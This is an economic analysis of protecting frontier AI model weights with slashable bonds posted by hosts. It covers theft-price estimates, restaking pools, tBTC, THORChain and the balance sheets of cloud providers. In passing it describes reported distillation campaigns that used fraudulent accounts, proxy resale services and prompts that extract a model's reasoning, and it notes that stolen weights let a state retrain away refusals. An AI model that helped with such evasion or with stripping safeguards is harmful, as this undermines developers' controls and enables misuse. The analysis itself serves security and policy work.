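In January 2025 China set up a national AI investment fund of about 60 billion yuan (roughly $8 billion). That money has to support many companies for years, and free alternatives might match a stolen model within a year, so $8 billion is better treated as a ceiling on what the weights would be worth than as an estimate. China's third national chip fund, from May 2024, is much larger at 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion), but it pays for factories and equipment that the country would still need if it had the weights.

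Smaller countries have lower ceilings. In 2025, for example, Britain promised its Sovereign AI Unit up to £500 million, about two-thirds of the budget for a tier 5 operation.

A government could also pay for weights out of its intelligence or defence budget, which can be many times larger than an AI fund. The funds are a ceiling on what governments have so far thought AI development worth as an investment, but they don't limit what a government might pay in a military emergency.

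### Distillation as a cheaper substitute

Distillation lets a developer avoid much of the cost of catching up. In September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency jointly accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The agencies wrote that the companies used fraudulent accounts and resale services, called transfer stations, that hide where a request comes from. The companies also used prompts that get a model to write out the reasoning behind an answer it has already given, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

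China rejects the accusation. CNN reported that a spokesperson for its Washington embassy called it a "deliberate attack on China's development and progress in the AI industry", and that foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning attributed China's progress to its self-reliance in science and technology. In April, the embassy called a similar White House claim "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns*. None of the six companies responded to requests for comment on the September advisory.

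Several of the agencies' claims are hard to check. They wrote that distillation forms "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy, according to CyberScoop. But SCSP recognizes real Chinese engineering gains and points out that benchmark scores can't separate those from gains due to distillation. Anthropic attributes at least 44.8 million exchanges with its Claude models to four Chinese companies, but nobody outside Anthropic has verified that count. The agencies wrote only that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", not that Beijing ordered them.

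They also disputed DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost, arguing that it leaves out the data the company got by distillation. DeepSeek had never presented that figure as the full cost. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that it excludes the company's earlier research and experiments, and that outside analysts put its spending on servers at about $1.6 billion.

The cost of distillation matters more to the theft price than who is right. Even at $1 an exchange, which is probably well above the average, 44.8 million exchanges would cost about $45 million, or less than 3% of the $1.7 billion that seven months of research might cost. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, said in April such campaigns let foreign companies release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction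 of the cost.

The value of distillation should not be subtracted from the $1.7 billion, because the seven-month gap is between American models and Chinese models that, on the American account, already rely on distillation. If American developers blocked distillation, the gap would probably widen and the weights would be worth more to a thief. Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, doubts that the government's plans will hinder Chinese developers much. If China's account is right and its progress is mostly its own, blocking distillation would have little effect on the gap or the value of the weights.

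### Free models and scarce chips

Any government can download Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which Epoch AI ranks as the strongest open-weight model on cyber tests. A state without an AI industry can therefore get within six or seven months of the frontier for free, so a stolen model is worth only its improvement over the free one. For most routine government work, such as translation and summarizing documents, that improvement is probably worth very little.

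A state also needs chips to run the stolen model. In the commercial estimate, 38,000 chips could serve a tenth of the usage of Anthropic's customers. A few government agencies need much less. About 5,000 chips could serve a little over 1% of Anthropic's customer usage, and renting them for seven months at $3 per chip-hour would cost about $77 million. China could find that many despite American export controls, since suspected smuggling through Malaysia alone would have brought in about 75,000. In January 2026 the United States also began reviewing sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to Chinese commercial buyers case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them.

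The chip shortage limits training far more than use. OpenAI reportedly trained Astra on 100,000 chips for three to four months, and a state with 5,000 would need years to do the same computation. Stealing the weights would let it skip training. The shortage lowers the price a commercial thief would pay, since that thief needs chips to serve every customer, but it may raise the price for a government that needs the model only for its own work.

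A state with few chips can't use stolen weights to build the next model. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, anyone with enough chips can use weights at once, whereas research methods help only those with the computing power, data and engineers to apply them. The methods can then improve several generations of models. A country with strong developers of its own might prefer the methods, which can leak in a conversation. The states best able to pay $1 billion for weights therefore have the most attractive alternatives.

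### Cyber operations, military use and safeguards

In June 2026 a body representing intelligence agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned that advanced models might within months be able to overwhelm the cyber defences of governments and businesses, according to NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn* (2026). The warning was a forecast and did not cover how much of the danger depends on having the newest model.

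Nevo and colleagues write that the strongest countries can run more than 100 operations a year in RAND's tier 4. At up to $10 million each, these would cost roughly $1 billion a year. If a stolen model halved that cost compared with the best free model, the state would save $500 million a year, or about $290 million in the seven months before the free models caught up. Halving is a generous assumption for a seven-month lead, but this estimate leaves out any value from attacking targets that the state couldn't reach before.

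Distillation does little to copy abilities that a developer doesn't sell. Anthropic, for example, gave its Mythos Preview model only a limited release, so a foreign company can't just open an account and collect answers. The weights may be the only complete source of such a model's abilities, which makes them worth more to a state than the weights of a model on general sale.

The military case is similar. An army can't safely send its secrets to an American company's service, which could record the requests or cut off access. With the weights, it can run the model on its own isolated computers. China's armed forces already do this with DeepSeek's models, and Just Security cites dozens of procurement contracts in which they bought systems built on them. A stolen model would give them better performance, since they can already run a model privately.

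Having the weights also lets a state remove a model's safeguards. The state can train the model further until it stops refusing harmful requests, and no developer can see what its users are doing or close their accounts. This is an advantage over a paid subscription. The advantage over a distilled model is small, since research suggests that distillation also weakens safeguards, according to Just Security. There is no advantage over an open-weight model, which the state can retrain in the same way. A state would be paying for the combination of frontier abilities and no restrictions, which only the stolen weights provide.

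These uses make it easier for hosts to sell the weights more than once. Unlike competing sellers, two governments that are not rivals can both use the same model in secret without reducing each other's gain. If each would pay $1 billion, the theft price is $2 billion, because the hosts risk the same bonds whether they sell once or twice.

### Hosts that a government can compel

The analysis so far assumes that the state has to persuade hosts to hand over their shares. A government with legal power over a host can order it to do so. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organizations to support and cooperate with state intelligence work, and many other governments also have powers to compel companies. The state then pays nothing, and no bond deters it, because the money at risk belongs to the host, which had no choice. The only defence is to pick hosts so that no government has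 legal power over k or more of them.

Even then, one compelled host in a 2-of-3 scheme has the same effect as a malicious one. It doubles the bond each host needs, to $4 billion in the worked example.

### A range for the theft price

The estimates below assume that the state has to buy the shares from hosts it can't compel, and that the hosts have a one-in-four chance of forfeiting their bonds. The estimates have to include whatever the state would spend on reimbursing hosts for forfeited bonds, since that money would come out of the same budget.

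| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis | Savings on cyber operations over seven months | Cost of a tier 5 operation against the developer | China's national AI fund |
| Theft price (V) | $0.3 billion | $1 billion | $8 billion |
| Coalition bond | $1.2 billion | $4 billion | $32 billion |
| Bond per host, 2 of 3 | $0.6 billion | $2 billion | $16 billion |

The central estimate is lower than the $1.7 billion estimated for months gained because a state that could steal the weights from the developer for $1 billion wouldn't pay the hosts much more. It is close to the commercial estimate partly by chance. The high estimate is a ceiling, and a government would pay more than $3 billion only if it expected a few months' lead to bring a military advantage. Some officials may well believe this, but no spending figure can show what it would be worth to them.

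The weakest assumption is that stealing the weights from the developer would take a tier 5 operation. If the reported security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic are right, a tier 4 operation costing about $10 million has a good chance of success, and no state would have reason to pay hosts anywhere near $1 billion. A coalition bond of around $40 million would then be enough to deter the hosts, but it would protect very little, because the state would steal the developer's copy instead.

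## Bonds posted in restaking pools and key-holding networks

If a state would pay $1 billion for a model's weights, three hosts in a 2-of-3 scheme have to lock up about $6 billion in total. Restaking pools already hold billions of dollars in cryptocurrency that a blockchain contract can confiscate, so a developer might hope to find the money there. The bond itself also has precedents, since some networks that guard bitcoin and other coins with split keys have asked their key holders to post more than they guard.

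### How restaking works

The Ethereum blockchain depends on people who stake its cryptocurrency, ether, meaning they lock it up as security and lose some of it if they break the rules. Restaking pledges the same ether as security for other services too. The largest restaking system is EigenLayer, which has been part of a wider product called EigenCloud since June 2025.

Restakers can deposit in two ways, according to ChainSecurity, a firm that audits blockchain contracts. They can hand over a liquid staking token, which is a tradable receipt for ether already staked on Ethereum, or run their own Ethereum validator (a computer that checks transactions) and pledge its ether directly. The depositor then delegates the stake to an operator, a company that runs software for the services. In a bond for model weights, the host would be the operator and the developer would set itself up as the service.

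Next, the operator decides how much of the stake each service may confiscate, or "slash". In an example from EigenCloud's *Unique Stake*, an operator has 100 ether and allocates 85 among several services. Each service can slash only its own allocation, and none can slash the other 15. An operator's first allocation takes about 17.5 days to take effect, which gives depositors time to react, according to EigenCloud's *Intro to Slashing on EigenLayer*.

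On EigenCloud, a service can slash an operator for any reason, up to the full allocation, without providing proof on the blockchain. That suits a theft of weights, where the evidence might be emails and bank records. But if the developer is the service, it judges its own accusations, so an independent arbitrator would have to control the slashing contract.

After seven days, the contract either destroys the forfeited money or sends it to a recipient named in advance, who could be the developer or an informer. Forfeited ether that a depositor had pledged directly from a validator stays locked for good, so a bond that pays a reward has to consist of tokens. EigenLayer's *ELIP-016* proposed the seven-day delay so that a small group of key holders could stop a transfer after a hack. EigenLayer's Protocol Council approved it in June 2026, as the forum user mcurtis reported in *Protocol Council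 Evaluation* (2026). That group could therefore also block the forfeiture of a host's bond.

Depositors must wait 100,800 Ethereum blocks, or about 14 days, to withdraw their stake, which remains slashable until then, according to EigenCloud's *Safety Delays*. Other pages give seven days because that was the delay before EigenLayer introduced slashing in April 2025, as EigenCloud's *Native ETH Restaking Withdrawal Delays* explains.

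EigenLayer's *Stake Guarantee Window* calculates its 14-day window by adding seven days for a service that checks its operators' stake once a week, three and a half days for someone to submit proof of a fault, and three and a half days for the service to cancel a mistaken slash. The calculation assumes that an observer submits the proof as soon as the fault happens, but proof that hosts pooled their shares might take months or years to emerge.

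Symbiotic, a smaller rival, is more flexible. Each of its vaults has its own fixed period, or epoch, and stake being withdrawn can still be slashed until the end of the following epoch, according to Symbiotic's documentation. With a seven-day epoch, a depositor who asks for the money on day 2 remains exposed for another 12 days. A much longer epoch would suit a weight bond better, if depositors would accept it.

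### How much the pools hold and earn

On 2 December 2026 EigenCloud held $4.18 billion, according to DefiLlama, a website that tracks money in blockchain applications. That was 28% less than a month earlier and 81% below the peak of $22.06 billion on 14 August 2025. The pool's earnings have fallen faster. The last column of the table shows each month's fees as a yearly return on the money in the pool at the end of that month.

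| Month | Pool at month end | Fees in the month | Yearly return |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | $14.0 billion | $19.0 million | 1.6% |
| August 2025 | $19.3 billion | $5.6 million | 0.35% |
| January 2026 | $12.2 billion | $5.3 million | 0.52% |
| June 2026 | $4.4 billion | $710,000 | 0.19% |
| November 2026 | $4.2 billion | $163,000 | 0.05% |

At the November rate, someone with $1 million in the pool would earn about $500 a year on top of the ordinary return from staking, and most of that seems to be subsidy. In the 30 days to 2 December, fees came to $171,086 and token incentives to $164,304, so the services that use the pool apparently paid for almost none of the security.

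Giveaways had also drawn in much of the money. During an earlier slump, Jaupi's *Ethereum Liquid Restaking Sector Slumps as Incentives Dry Up* quoted a researcher who said that people hoping for free tokens had "wildly inflated" deposits. A developer who wanted to use the pool couldn't count on such depositors to stay.

Depositors accept a return of only 0.05% a year because they can leave in two weeks and face little risk of slashing. A developer might not be able to rent a bond for weights at that rate, because the bond would have to stay locked far longer and depositors would have to trust a host not to sell its share.

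DefiLlama's December total for restaking is $4.71 billion across 14 systems, which leaves about $530 million for the 13 besides EigenCloud. Protofire's *EigenLayer vs Symbiotic vs Babylon* (2026), a guide from a company that builds services on EigenLayer, put Symbiotic at about $329 million in July and Babylon, which lets people pledge bitcoin, at about $3.3 billion. Babylon's figure is far more than $530 million, so DefiLlama may count most of its bitcoin elsewhere, or Babylon may have shrunk. If Babylon still holds the full $3.3 billion, the pools together have about $8 billion.

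The next table compares EigenCloud's pool with the earlier estimates of the theft price. It assumes a 2-of-3 scheme and a one-in-four chance that colluding hosts forfeit their bonds, so the three hosts together must lock up six times the theft price.

| Estimate | Theft price | Total locked | Compared with the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial buyer, low | $140 million | $0.8 billion | 20% |
| State, low | $300 million | $1.8 billion | 43% |
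| Commercial buyer, central | $590 million | $3.5 billion | 85% |
| State, central | $1 billion | $6 billion | 1.4 times |
| Commercial buyer, high | $3.1 billion | $18.6 billion | 4.5 times |
| State, high | $8 billion | $48 billion | 11.5 times |

If a developer could use the entire pool to secure a single model, the bond could deter a sale worth up to about $700 million. At the August 2025 peak, the limit would have been about $3.7 billion, so the pool's usefulness depends heavily on the date of the contract.

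### Why the pool offers less security than its size suggests

Much of the money isn't available to any one service. EigenCloud's *Introducing the EigenLayer Security Model* distinguishes an operator's total stake, everything people have delegated to it, from its unique stake, the part a particular service can slash. Three operators with 100 ether each have a total stake of 300 ether. If each allocates a tenth of its stake to a developer, the developer can slash only 30 ether.

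Some of the allocated money may also be about to leave, so EigenLayer's researchers calculate the amount a service can rely on by subtracting pending withdrawals and pending reductions in its allocation. Suppose an operator has 100 ether, depositors have asked to withdraw 20, and the operator is cutting its allocation to the service from 30% to 20%. The service can rely on 20% of 80, or 16 ether, but the headline total still includes all 100. *ELIP-016* adds that some operators and services that have stopped working still have stake delegated to them.

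A bigger problem for deterrence is that the bonded money usually belongs to someone other than the host. Suppose a host posts a $2 billion bond but owns only 5% of it, and depositors own the rest. If the host sells its share of the weights for $500 million and has a one-in-four chance of forfeiting the bond, its own expected loss is $25 million. The depositors, who had no say in the sale, have an expected loss of $475 million, so only the host's own $100 million counts in the bond formula.

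Depositors have some reason to choose honest hosts, and a host that lost $1.9 billion of other people's money would struggle to attract more. But they can't see whether a host has copied a file. EigenCloud's *Slashable Stake Risks* makes depositors responsible for monitoring how their operators allocate the stake, and a commenter on *ELIP-016* points out that nothing alerts them when a service slashes their operator. (The commenter was proposing to build such an alert.)

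The developer could require each host to own the stake it pledges. EigenLayer would then hold the bond and carry out any forfeiture, but the hosts would have to find the money themselves. Delegated stake could still compensate the developer, who could collect the depositors' money after a theft even if the threat of forfeiture had not deterred the host.

The value of the bond also changes with the price of ether. If ether falls by 30%, two hosts that each posted $2 billion have a total of $2.8 billion at stake instead of $4 billion, and a buyer can persuade them with a little more than $700 million. EigenCloud's pool shrank by 8% in one day in November 2026 because of both price changes and withdrawals, which DefiLlama's total doesn't separate. Hosts could avoid this risk by posting tokens tied to the dollar, which both EigenLayer and Symbiotic can accept, but most of what EigenLayer now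 holds is ether.

Tokens that stand for restaked ether can fail in other ways. Protofire reports that Kelp, which issues one such token, lost about $292 million in April 2026 through an attack on the bridge that moves the token between blockchains. The pool may not last either. Karak, once a leading restaking system with more than $700 million, had left the business by mid-2026 and held about $6.6 million. A developer would need a bond that outlasts both the hosting contract and the company that runs the pool.

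Combining several pools would raise more money. However, *Economic Security of a Combination of Restaking Protocols*, a summary of research by a firm that builds such combinations, warns that an attacker can target the pool with the least stake, just as a buyer would target the smallest of several unequal bonds. The summary reports tighter guarantees when all the pools share one group of operators and one set of slashing rules.

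### One stake behind several services

EigenLayer's original appeal was that the same stake could secure many services at once. Durvasula and Roughgarden (2024), in *Robust Restaking Networks*, call such a network secure if no group of operators can gain more by attacking any set of services than it would lose in stake. In one of their examples, three operators with one unit of stake each can gain four units by corrupting four services. They would lose only three units, so the attack is profitable.

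Checking every combination of operators and services takes impractically long in a large network, so EigenLayer proposed a simpler test. Each operator's stake has to be at least the sum, over all its services, of

(its share of the stake behind the service) × (profit from an attack ÷ fraction of that stake an attack needs)

The test assumes that attackers always lose their stake. Hosts that sell weights for $1 billion have only a one-in-four chance of losing theirs, so the profit to enter is $4 billion. In a 2-of-3 scheme with equal bonds, each host has a third of the stake and an attack needs two thirds of it. The test gives ⅓ × $4 billion ÷ ⅔, or $2 billion per host, which matches the bond formula.

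If the same three hosts also hold shares of a second model of equal value, the sum doubles and each host must post $4 billion. Reusing one stake for several models therefore saves nothing when the same hosts hold all of them.

Reusing bonds also lets a loss in one place cause losses elsewhere. In an example adapted from one of Durvasula and Roughgarden's proofs, a buyer would pay $1 billion for weights split between two hosts, and colluders are certain to lose their bonds. Host A has posted $10 million and host B $990 million, so the hosts would only break even by selling. Then a software error in an unrelated service wipes out A's bond. The two hosts now have $990 million at stake, and selling the weights would leave them $10 million ahead. If they sell, B loses its bond too, so an accident that destroyed 1% of the money leads to the loss of all of it. Durvasula and Roughgarden prove that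 without spare stake, an arbitrarily small accident can have this effect.

Some spare stake limits the damage. If every group's stake has to exceed its possible profit by 10%, the two hosts must post $1.1 billion, and an accident has to destroy more than $100 million before the sale pays. The general argument takes only a few steps:

1. An accident destroys an amount D of stake. Afterwards some hosts, whose remaining stake is B, find an attack whose profit is larger than B.
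2. Before the accident, those hosts and the accident's victims could have made the same attack together. Their combined stake, B + D, was therefore at least 1.1 times the profit.
3. So B + D is more than 1.1 × B, which means that B is less than ten times D.

With 10% to spare, the further loss is less than ten times the first. If an accident destroyed 0.1% of a $4.18 billion pool, or about $4 million, the total loss would be less than 1.1%, or about $46 million. With 50% to spare, the further loss is less than twice the first. In general, if the spare stake is a fraction γ of the possible profit and an accident destroys a fraction ψ of all the stake, the total loss is less than (1 + 1/γ) × ψ of the stake. Durvasula and Roughgarden show that no smaller limit holds for every network.

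The guarantee is hard for a developer to use. *How much should you pay for restaking security?* (2024) points out that the guarantee requires spare stake throughout the network, including behind services the developer knows nothing about. Durvasula and Roughgarden also give a local version for a group of services, but it covers only operators that serve nobody outside the group, and only attacks in which every participant adds to the profit. Both versions take the profit from each attack as given, and for model weights that is the hardest number to estimate.

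EigenLayer has since taken a simpler approach, in which unique stake belongs to one service at a time. Another service can't slash a bond that a host has allocated to the developer, so losses can't spread in this way. But the developer gives up the savings from sharing stake, and a $4.18 billion pool can back at most $4.18 billion of these bonds across all its services.

### tBTC's 150% bonds

The nearest precedent for a bond on secret shares comes from tBTC, a token on Ethereum that represents bitcoin held in reserve. Signers, which can be companies or individuals, hold shares of the key to the reserve and have to cooperate to move coins. In the first version, which opened in September 2020, someone who deposited 10 bitcoin was assigned three signers, who had to post ether worth 10 to 15 bitcoin, according to Threshold Network's *Examining the ‘Honesty’ Assumption*. The target was 150% of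 the value of the bitcoin they guarded, so signers who stole it would lose more than they gained.

According to tBTC's own description, anyone could prove a theft by presenting the unauthorised signature to a contract. The contract would then auction the signers' ether to buy back and destroy the same amount of tBTC, and whoever reported the theft would receive any ether left over, though no such theft ever happened. All three signers had to take part in any signature, so there was no need to work out which of them were guilty.

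A bond of 150% of the bitcoin's value was enough because a theft of bitcoin shows up at once on a public ledger. Signers who stole were nearly certain to lose their bonds, so they needed to post only slightly more than the bitcoin was worth, and the rest of the bond covered changes in price. Under later rules, described in Keep Network's *Announcing Lower C-ratios tBTC*, a bond that started at 150% could fall to 105% before the signers received a warning, and the contract sold it at 101%. Because bonds were posted in ether, ether had to lose about a third of its value against bitcoin before the contract sold the bond.

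Weight theft leaves no public record, so hosts that steal weights might keep their bonds. If the theft were worth $1 billion to them, a bond of 150% of that would be $1.5 billion. With a one-in-four chance of forfeiture, they would expect to lose $375 million and gain $1 billion. A 150% bond deters theft only if the chance of forfeiture is at least two in three.

tBTC abandoned the bonds because they tied up too much money. The first version had a ceiling of 1,000 bitcoin, and Keep Network's *tBTC v2* blamed the collateral for having "throttled its scale". The second version opened in January 2023 and picks 100 signers at random for each reserve, 51 of whom have to cooperate to move the coins, according to Threshold Network's *The Evolution of tBTC and the End of Over-Collateralization*. The same article puts the total that tBTC has handled since it began at more than 8,000 bitcoin, worth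 about $560 million when the article appeared. Guarding that much at once under the old rules would have taken $840 million in ether.

Random selection protects the reserve only if most signers are honest, so Threshold Network now chooses signers from an approved list. Threshold Network's *The Path to Permissionlessness* explains that this is partly because the signing software can't identify a signer who misbehaves. The network now relies on trust in known companies instead of money at risk, which is similar to relying on franchise value.

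These accounts come from the organisations that built both versions, which had a reason to make the old one look outdated. Still, the ceiling of 1,000 bitcoin supports their explanation. A frontier developer could pay for bonds more easily than tBTC could. The fee that tBTC's signers earned when someone created new tBTC had to cover the cost of locking up one and a half times the value of the coins. The central theft price for Anthropic's weights is only about 3% of the company's revenue over the four months in which a model leads, so even bonds of six times the theft price would be small next to that revenue.

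### THORChain and a single bad node

THORChain, a network for exchanging one cryptocurrency for another, still uses bonds. It keeps coins in vaults and splits each vault's key among independent companies and individuals, called node operators, so that none of them ever has the whole key. The operators post bonds in RUNE, the network's own token. THORChain's target is $2 of bonds for every $1 of outside coins in its pools. Two thirds of a vault's nodes have to sign to move its coins, so colluders would risk about $1.33 for every dollar they stole. That deters them if the chance of forfeiture is above 75%.

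The network keeps to the target by giving more of its income to the people who post bonds when there are too few bonds, and more to the people who supply coins for trading when there are too many. Wheeler, who wants the system changed, writes on THORChain's blog that it worked more or less well for the first three and a half years, but he objects that the suppliers of coins earn very little when bonds are scarce. If hosts' bonds had to grow with the value of a developer's model, the developer would likewise have to pay the hosts more or keep fewer models with them.

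In THORChain, as in EigenLayer, much of the money at risk doesn't belong to the operators. A node needs a bond of at least 300,000 RUNE. THORChain's *Pooled THORNodes* explains that few people have both that much RUNE and the skill to run a node, so outside investors can supply part of the bond. Unlike EigenLayer's depositors, these investors are supposed to know the operator and have an agreement with them.

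In May 2026 thieves took about $10.7 million from one of THORChain's vaults, The Defiant reported. The suspect was a node that had joined two days earlier with a bond of about 635,000 RUNE, according to Rekt's *THORChain*. That bond would have covered the loss only if RUNE had been worth at least about $17. RUNE traded well below that price throughout 2024 and 2025, so the bond was almost certainly worth much less than the stolen coins. The token then lost 15% of its value within a day, which reduced the dollar value of every bond on the network.

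The 2:1 target assumes that a thief needs the cooperation of many nodes, each with a bond to lose. THORChain found that a software flaw had let the attacker obtain the whole key without that cooperation. The vault's other operators could still have lost their bonds, because THORChain's rules hold all of a vault's operators responsible for an unauthorised transfer. If the three hosts in the worked case ran software with a similar flaw, one host could rebuild the weights alone. It would risk only its own $2 billion and could keep the buyer's whole payment, so its bond would have to be twice as large.

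### Collateral in AI compute networks

Some networks that rent out computing power for AI already take collateral from hosts. On Gonka, a host's voting power depends on its weight, a measure of how much computing it has contributed. According to Gonka's *Collateral* documentation, every host gets 20% of its weight unconditionally and needs collateral for the rest. A host with a weight of 1,000 needs 3,360 ngonka, or 3,360 billionths of a GNK, the network's coin. The documentation describes the amounts as "relatively small" and suggests depositing up to twice the minimum.

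Lium, a marketplace for renting AI chips, bases its collateral on rent, but its documentation gives two different minimums: seven days' rent and 24 hours' rent. For a server with eight chips at $3 an hour each, those come to $4,032 and $576. The server's disks could easily hold a share of a trillion-weight model, for which a buyer might pay hundreds of millions of dollars.

Gonka slashes a host's collateral for returning invalid results or going offline, and Lium does so if the host removes a machine while a customer is renting it. On Lium, the marketplace owner decides whether to slash, and the contract destroys the money. Hosts on both networks accept that someone else can confiscate their deposit, as they would have to under a weight bond. But neither network's collateral is meant to prevent theft, so a provider that copied a customer's private weights and kept the machine running would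 get its collateral back in full.

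## What hosts' balance sheets and guarantee markets could carry

Each of the three hosts in the worked case has to lock up $2 billion, which is more than restaking pools could reliably supply. The money would have to come from the hosts, or from an insurer or bank that promises to pay on their behalf. The smaller hosts that need a bond can't raise that much, though Amazon or Microsoft, which hardly need one, easily could.

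### Three sizes of bond

Suppose again that a buyer would pay $1 billion for the weights and that any two of three hosts can rebuild them. Each host has to post $1 billion if colluders have an even chance of forfeiting their bonds, $10 billion if the chance is one in twenty, and $50 billion if it is one in a hundred. The table compares these bonds with what each host owns, earns or can raise.

| Host | Measure | Amount | $1 billion bond | $10 billion bond | $50 billion bond |
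|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Operating cash flow, year to September 2026 | $168 billion | 0.6% | 6% | 30% |
| Amazon | Equity, March 2026 | $442 billion | 0.2% | 2% | 11% |
| Alphabet | Operating cash flow, year to September 2026 | $180 billion | 0.6% | 6% | 28% |
| Microsoft | Operating cash flow, nine months to March 2026 | $127 billion | 0.8% | 8% | 39% |
| Microsoft | Cash and short-term investments, December 2025 | $89 billion | 1% | 11% | 56% |
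| SpaceX | Expected proceeds of its stock market listing | $85 billion | 1% | 12% | 59% |
| Oracle | Most it will newly raise for AI through fiscal 2030 | $20 billion | 5% | 50% | 250% |
| CoreWeave | Equity, September 2025 | $3.9 billion | 26% | 260% | 1,300% |

Operating cash flow is the cash a business brings in before it pays for new buildings and equipment. Equity is what the owners would have left if the company paid all its debts. Amazon's cash flow is from the third-quarter results it published in October (Amazon, 2026). Alphabet's is the sum of its capital spending and free cash flow, both given by Rijo (2026) in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*. Microsoft's two figures are from its *Earnings Release FY26 Q3* and *Earnings Release FY26 Q2*.

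SpaceX is on the list because its AI division, xAI, agreed to rent computing capacity to Anthropic for up to $15 billion a year, according to Epoch AI. The $85 billion is the minimum Axios expected SpaceX to raise (*Wall Street is raining unprecedented cash on the hyperscalers*, 2026). Oracle's $20 billion is a limit the company set in October, according to CNA (*Microsoft's cloud growth, cash flow offer respite from AI spending fears*).

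The largest hosts could afford even the largest of these bonds. Amazon expects to spend $220 billion on capital projects in 2026 (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*). That is about $600 million a day, so a $2 billion bond would equal three or four days of that spending. Amazon (2026) reported raising $53.4 billion of long-term debt in the first quarter of 2026, slightly more than the $50 billion bond. Microsoft paid its shareholders $10.2 billion in dividends and share repurchases between July and September (Xinhua, 2026, *Microsoft's quarterly revenue rises 19 pct, net income up 32 pct*), so it could fund the $10 billion bond by skipping one quarter's payments.

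### Capital spending has overtaken cash flow

These companies have less spare cash than their size suggests, because they are spending it on data centers. Epoch AI found that the combined capital spending of the five largest spenders, Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle, grew by about 70% a year from the second quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2026, while their operating cash flow grew by about 23% a year. Epoch AI projected that capital spending would equal operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. After that, the companies can only keep increasing their spending by using up savings, borrowing or selling stock.

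Epoch AI describes the projection as a simple extrapolation. The crossover falls between the second and fourth quarters of 2026, depending on the quarter in which the cash flow trend starts. Adjusting for seasonality delays it by about a quarter.

Results for July to September suggest the crossover happened on time. Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft had a combined free cash flow (operating cash flow minus capital spending) of about −$24 billion. Alphabet's was −$9.1 billion and Microsoft's was +$18.6 billion. Amazon reports its figure for a whole year at a time, and it fell from −$7.6 billion for the year to June, according to advertising.gr's *Amazon* (2026), to −$42.4 billion for the year to September. Amazon's latest quarter was therefore about $35 billion worse than the same quarter of 2025, when it roughly broke even.

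Oracle can't have made up the difference, because its capital spending was 174% of its operating cash flow in its last fiscal year, according to The Next Web's *Big Tech's AI spending is catching up with its cash flow* (2026). Meta has said it will spend up to $145 billion this year, or about $36 billion a quarter. To bring the group back to zero, Meta would have had to take in at least $60 billion in three months, while Alphabet took in $42.3 billion.

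Individual companies have strayed far from the trend. Epoch AI expected Alphabet's free cash flow to turn negative in early 2027, but it was already negative in the second quarter of 2026. The shortfall may be partly temporary, since $17.4 billion of Alphabet's cash went into inventory, unpaid customer bills and similar items in the third quarter, and some of that should come back. Microsoft's free cash flow was about $10 billion higher than analysts expected, partly because suppliers delivered some data center capacity late. Amazon collects a lot of cash at Christmas, so the group's free cash flow could be positive again for a quarter.

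Investors have covered the shortfall so far. Axios reported that the five companies raised $255 billion in debt and stock in roughly the first five months of 2026, more than twice the total for all of 2025. Alphabet then sold $28.7 billion of notes and $12.4 billion of stock between July and September. FactSet (2026) puts the five companies' total debt at about $700 billion. New debt paid for 9% of their capital spending in fiscal 2024 and 32% in the year to mid-2026.

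Hosts would now probably have to fund a bond of any size by borrowing or by diverting money from data centers. Four of the five could borrow without much trouble, because they still owe no more than about a year's earnings before interest, tax and depreciation. Oracle has less room to borrow, and in July the rating agency S&P cut Oracle's credit rating to BBB−, one notch above speculative grade.

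### Why size alone misleads

Alphabet's total assets passed $1 trillion in September 2026, up from $595 billion at the end of 2025. Its latest filing also lists $1.08 trillion of commitments that run past 2031 (Rijo, 2026, *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*). Many large companies have similar obligations that don't count as debt. FactSet found that the five largest spenders had signed about $820 billion of lease-related commitments not yet recorded as liabilities.

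Most of what these companies own would also make a poor bond. At the end of 2025 Microsoft had $665 billion of assets, of which $261 billion was property and equipment and $120 billion was goodwill, the amount it paid for other companies above the value of their separate assets. Only 13% was cash and short-term investments. An escrow holder could in principle accept a claim on a data center, but would have trouble selling it quickly, and the chips inside lose value every year.

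A large host may also need to post several bonds. Amazon's Bedrock service offers models from OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXAI, among others. If these three developers split their weights among hosts and each required its own $10 billion bond, Amazon would have to lock up $30 billion, or 18% of a year's operating cash flow.

A cloud provider can sign the contract through a subsidiary that owns little, in which case the developer needs a guarantee from the parent company.

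### Giants with much to lose and small hosts with little money

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, made an operating profit of $17.8 billion between July and September 2026, or about $71 billion a year. A $2 billion bond is about ten days of that profit. In the worked case, no bond is needed if each colluding host would lose $1 billion of future business, which is 1.4% of AWS's annual profit. Amazon also owns part of Anthropic and recorded a $9.5 billion gain on that investment in one quarter of 2025, so a theft that damaged Anthropic would damage Amazon too.

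Long contracts somewhat weaken the threat of losing customers. Microsoft's customers have contracted for $677 billion of products and services that it has yet to deliver, so many of them couldn't leave at once if it were caught selling a share. The damage would fall mainly on renewals and new business, but even a tiny fraction of that business would be worth more than a $2 billion bond.

CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips and became one of Anthropic's compute suppliers in April 2026, had about $19 billion of debt and just under $4 billion of equity in September 2025. A $2 billion bond would have been about half of that equity, though CoreWeave has raised more money since. Much of its debt is secured on its chips and customer contracts, so its lenders have first claim on the assets it could otherwise pledge.

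Losing Microsoft, which provided 62% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2024, could ruin the company. That threat is a weaker deterrent for a host already close to bankruptcy. For a hosting company worth $50 million, the required bond would be 40 times its value.

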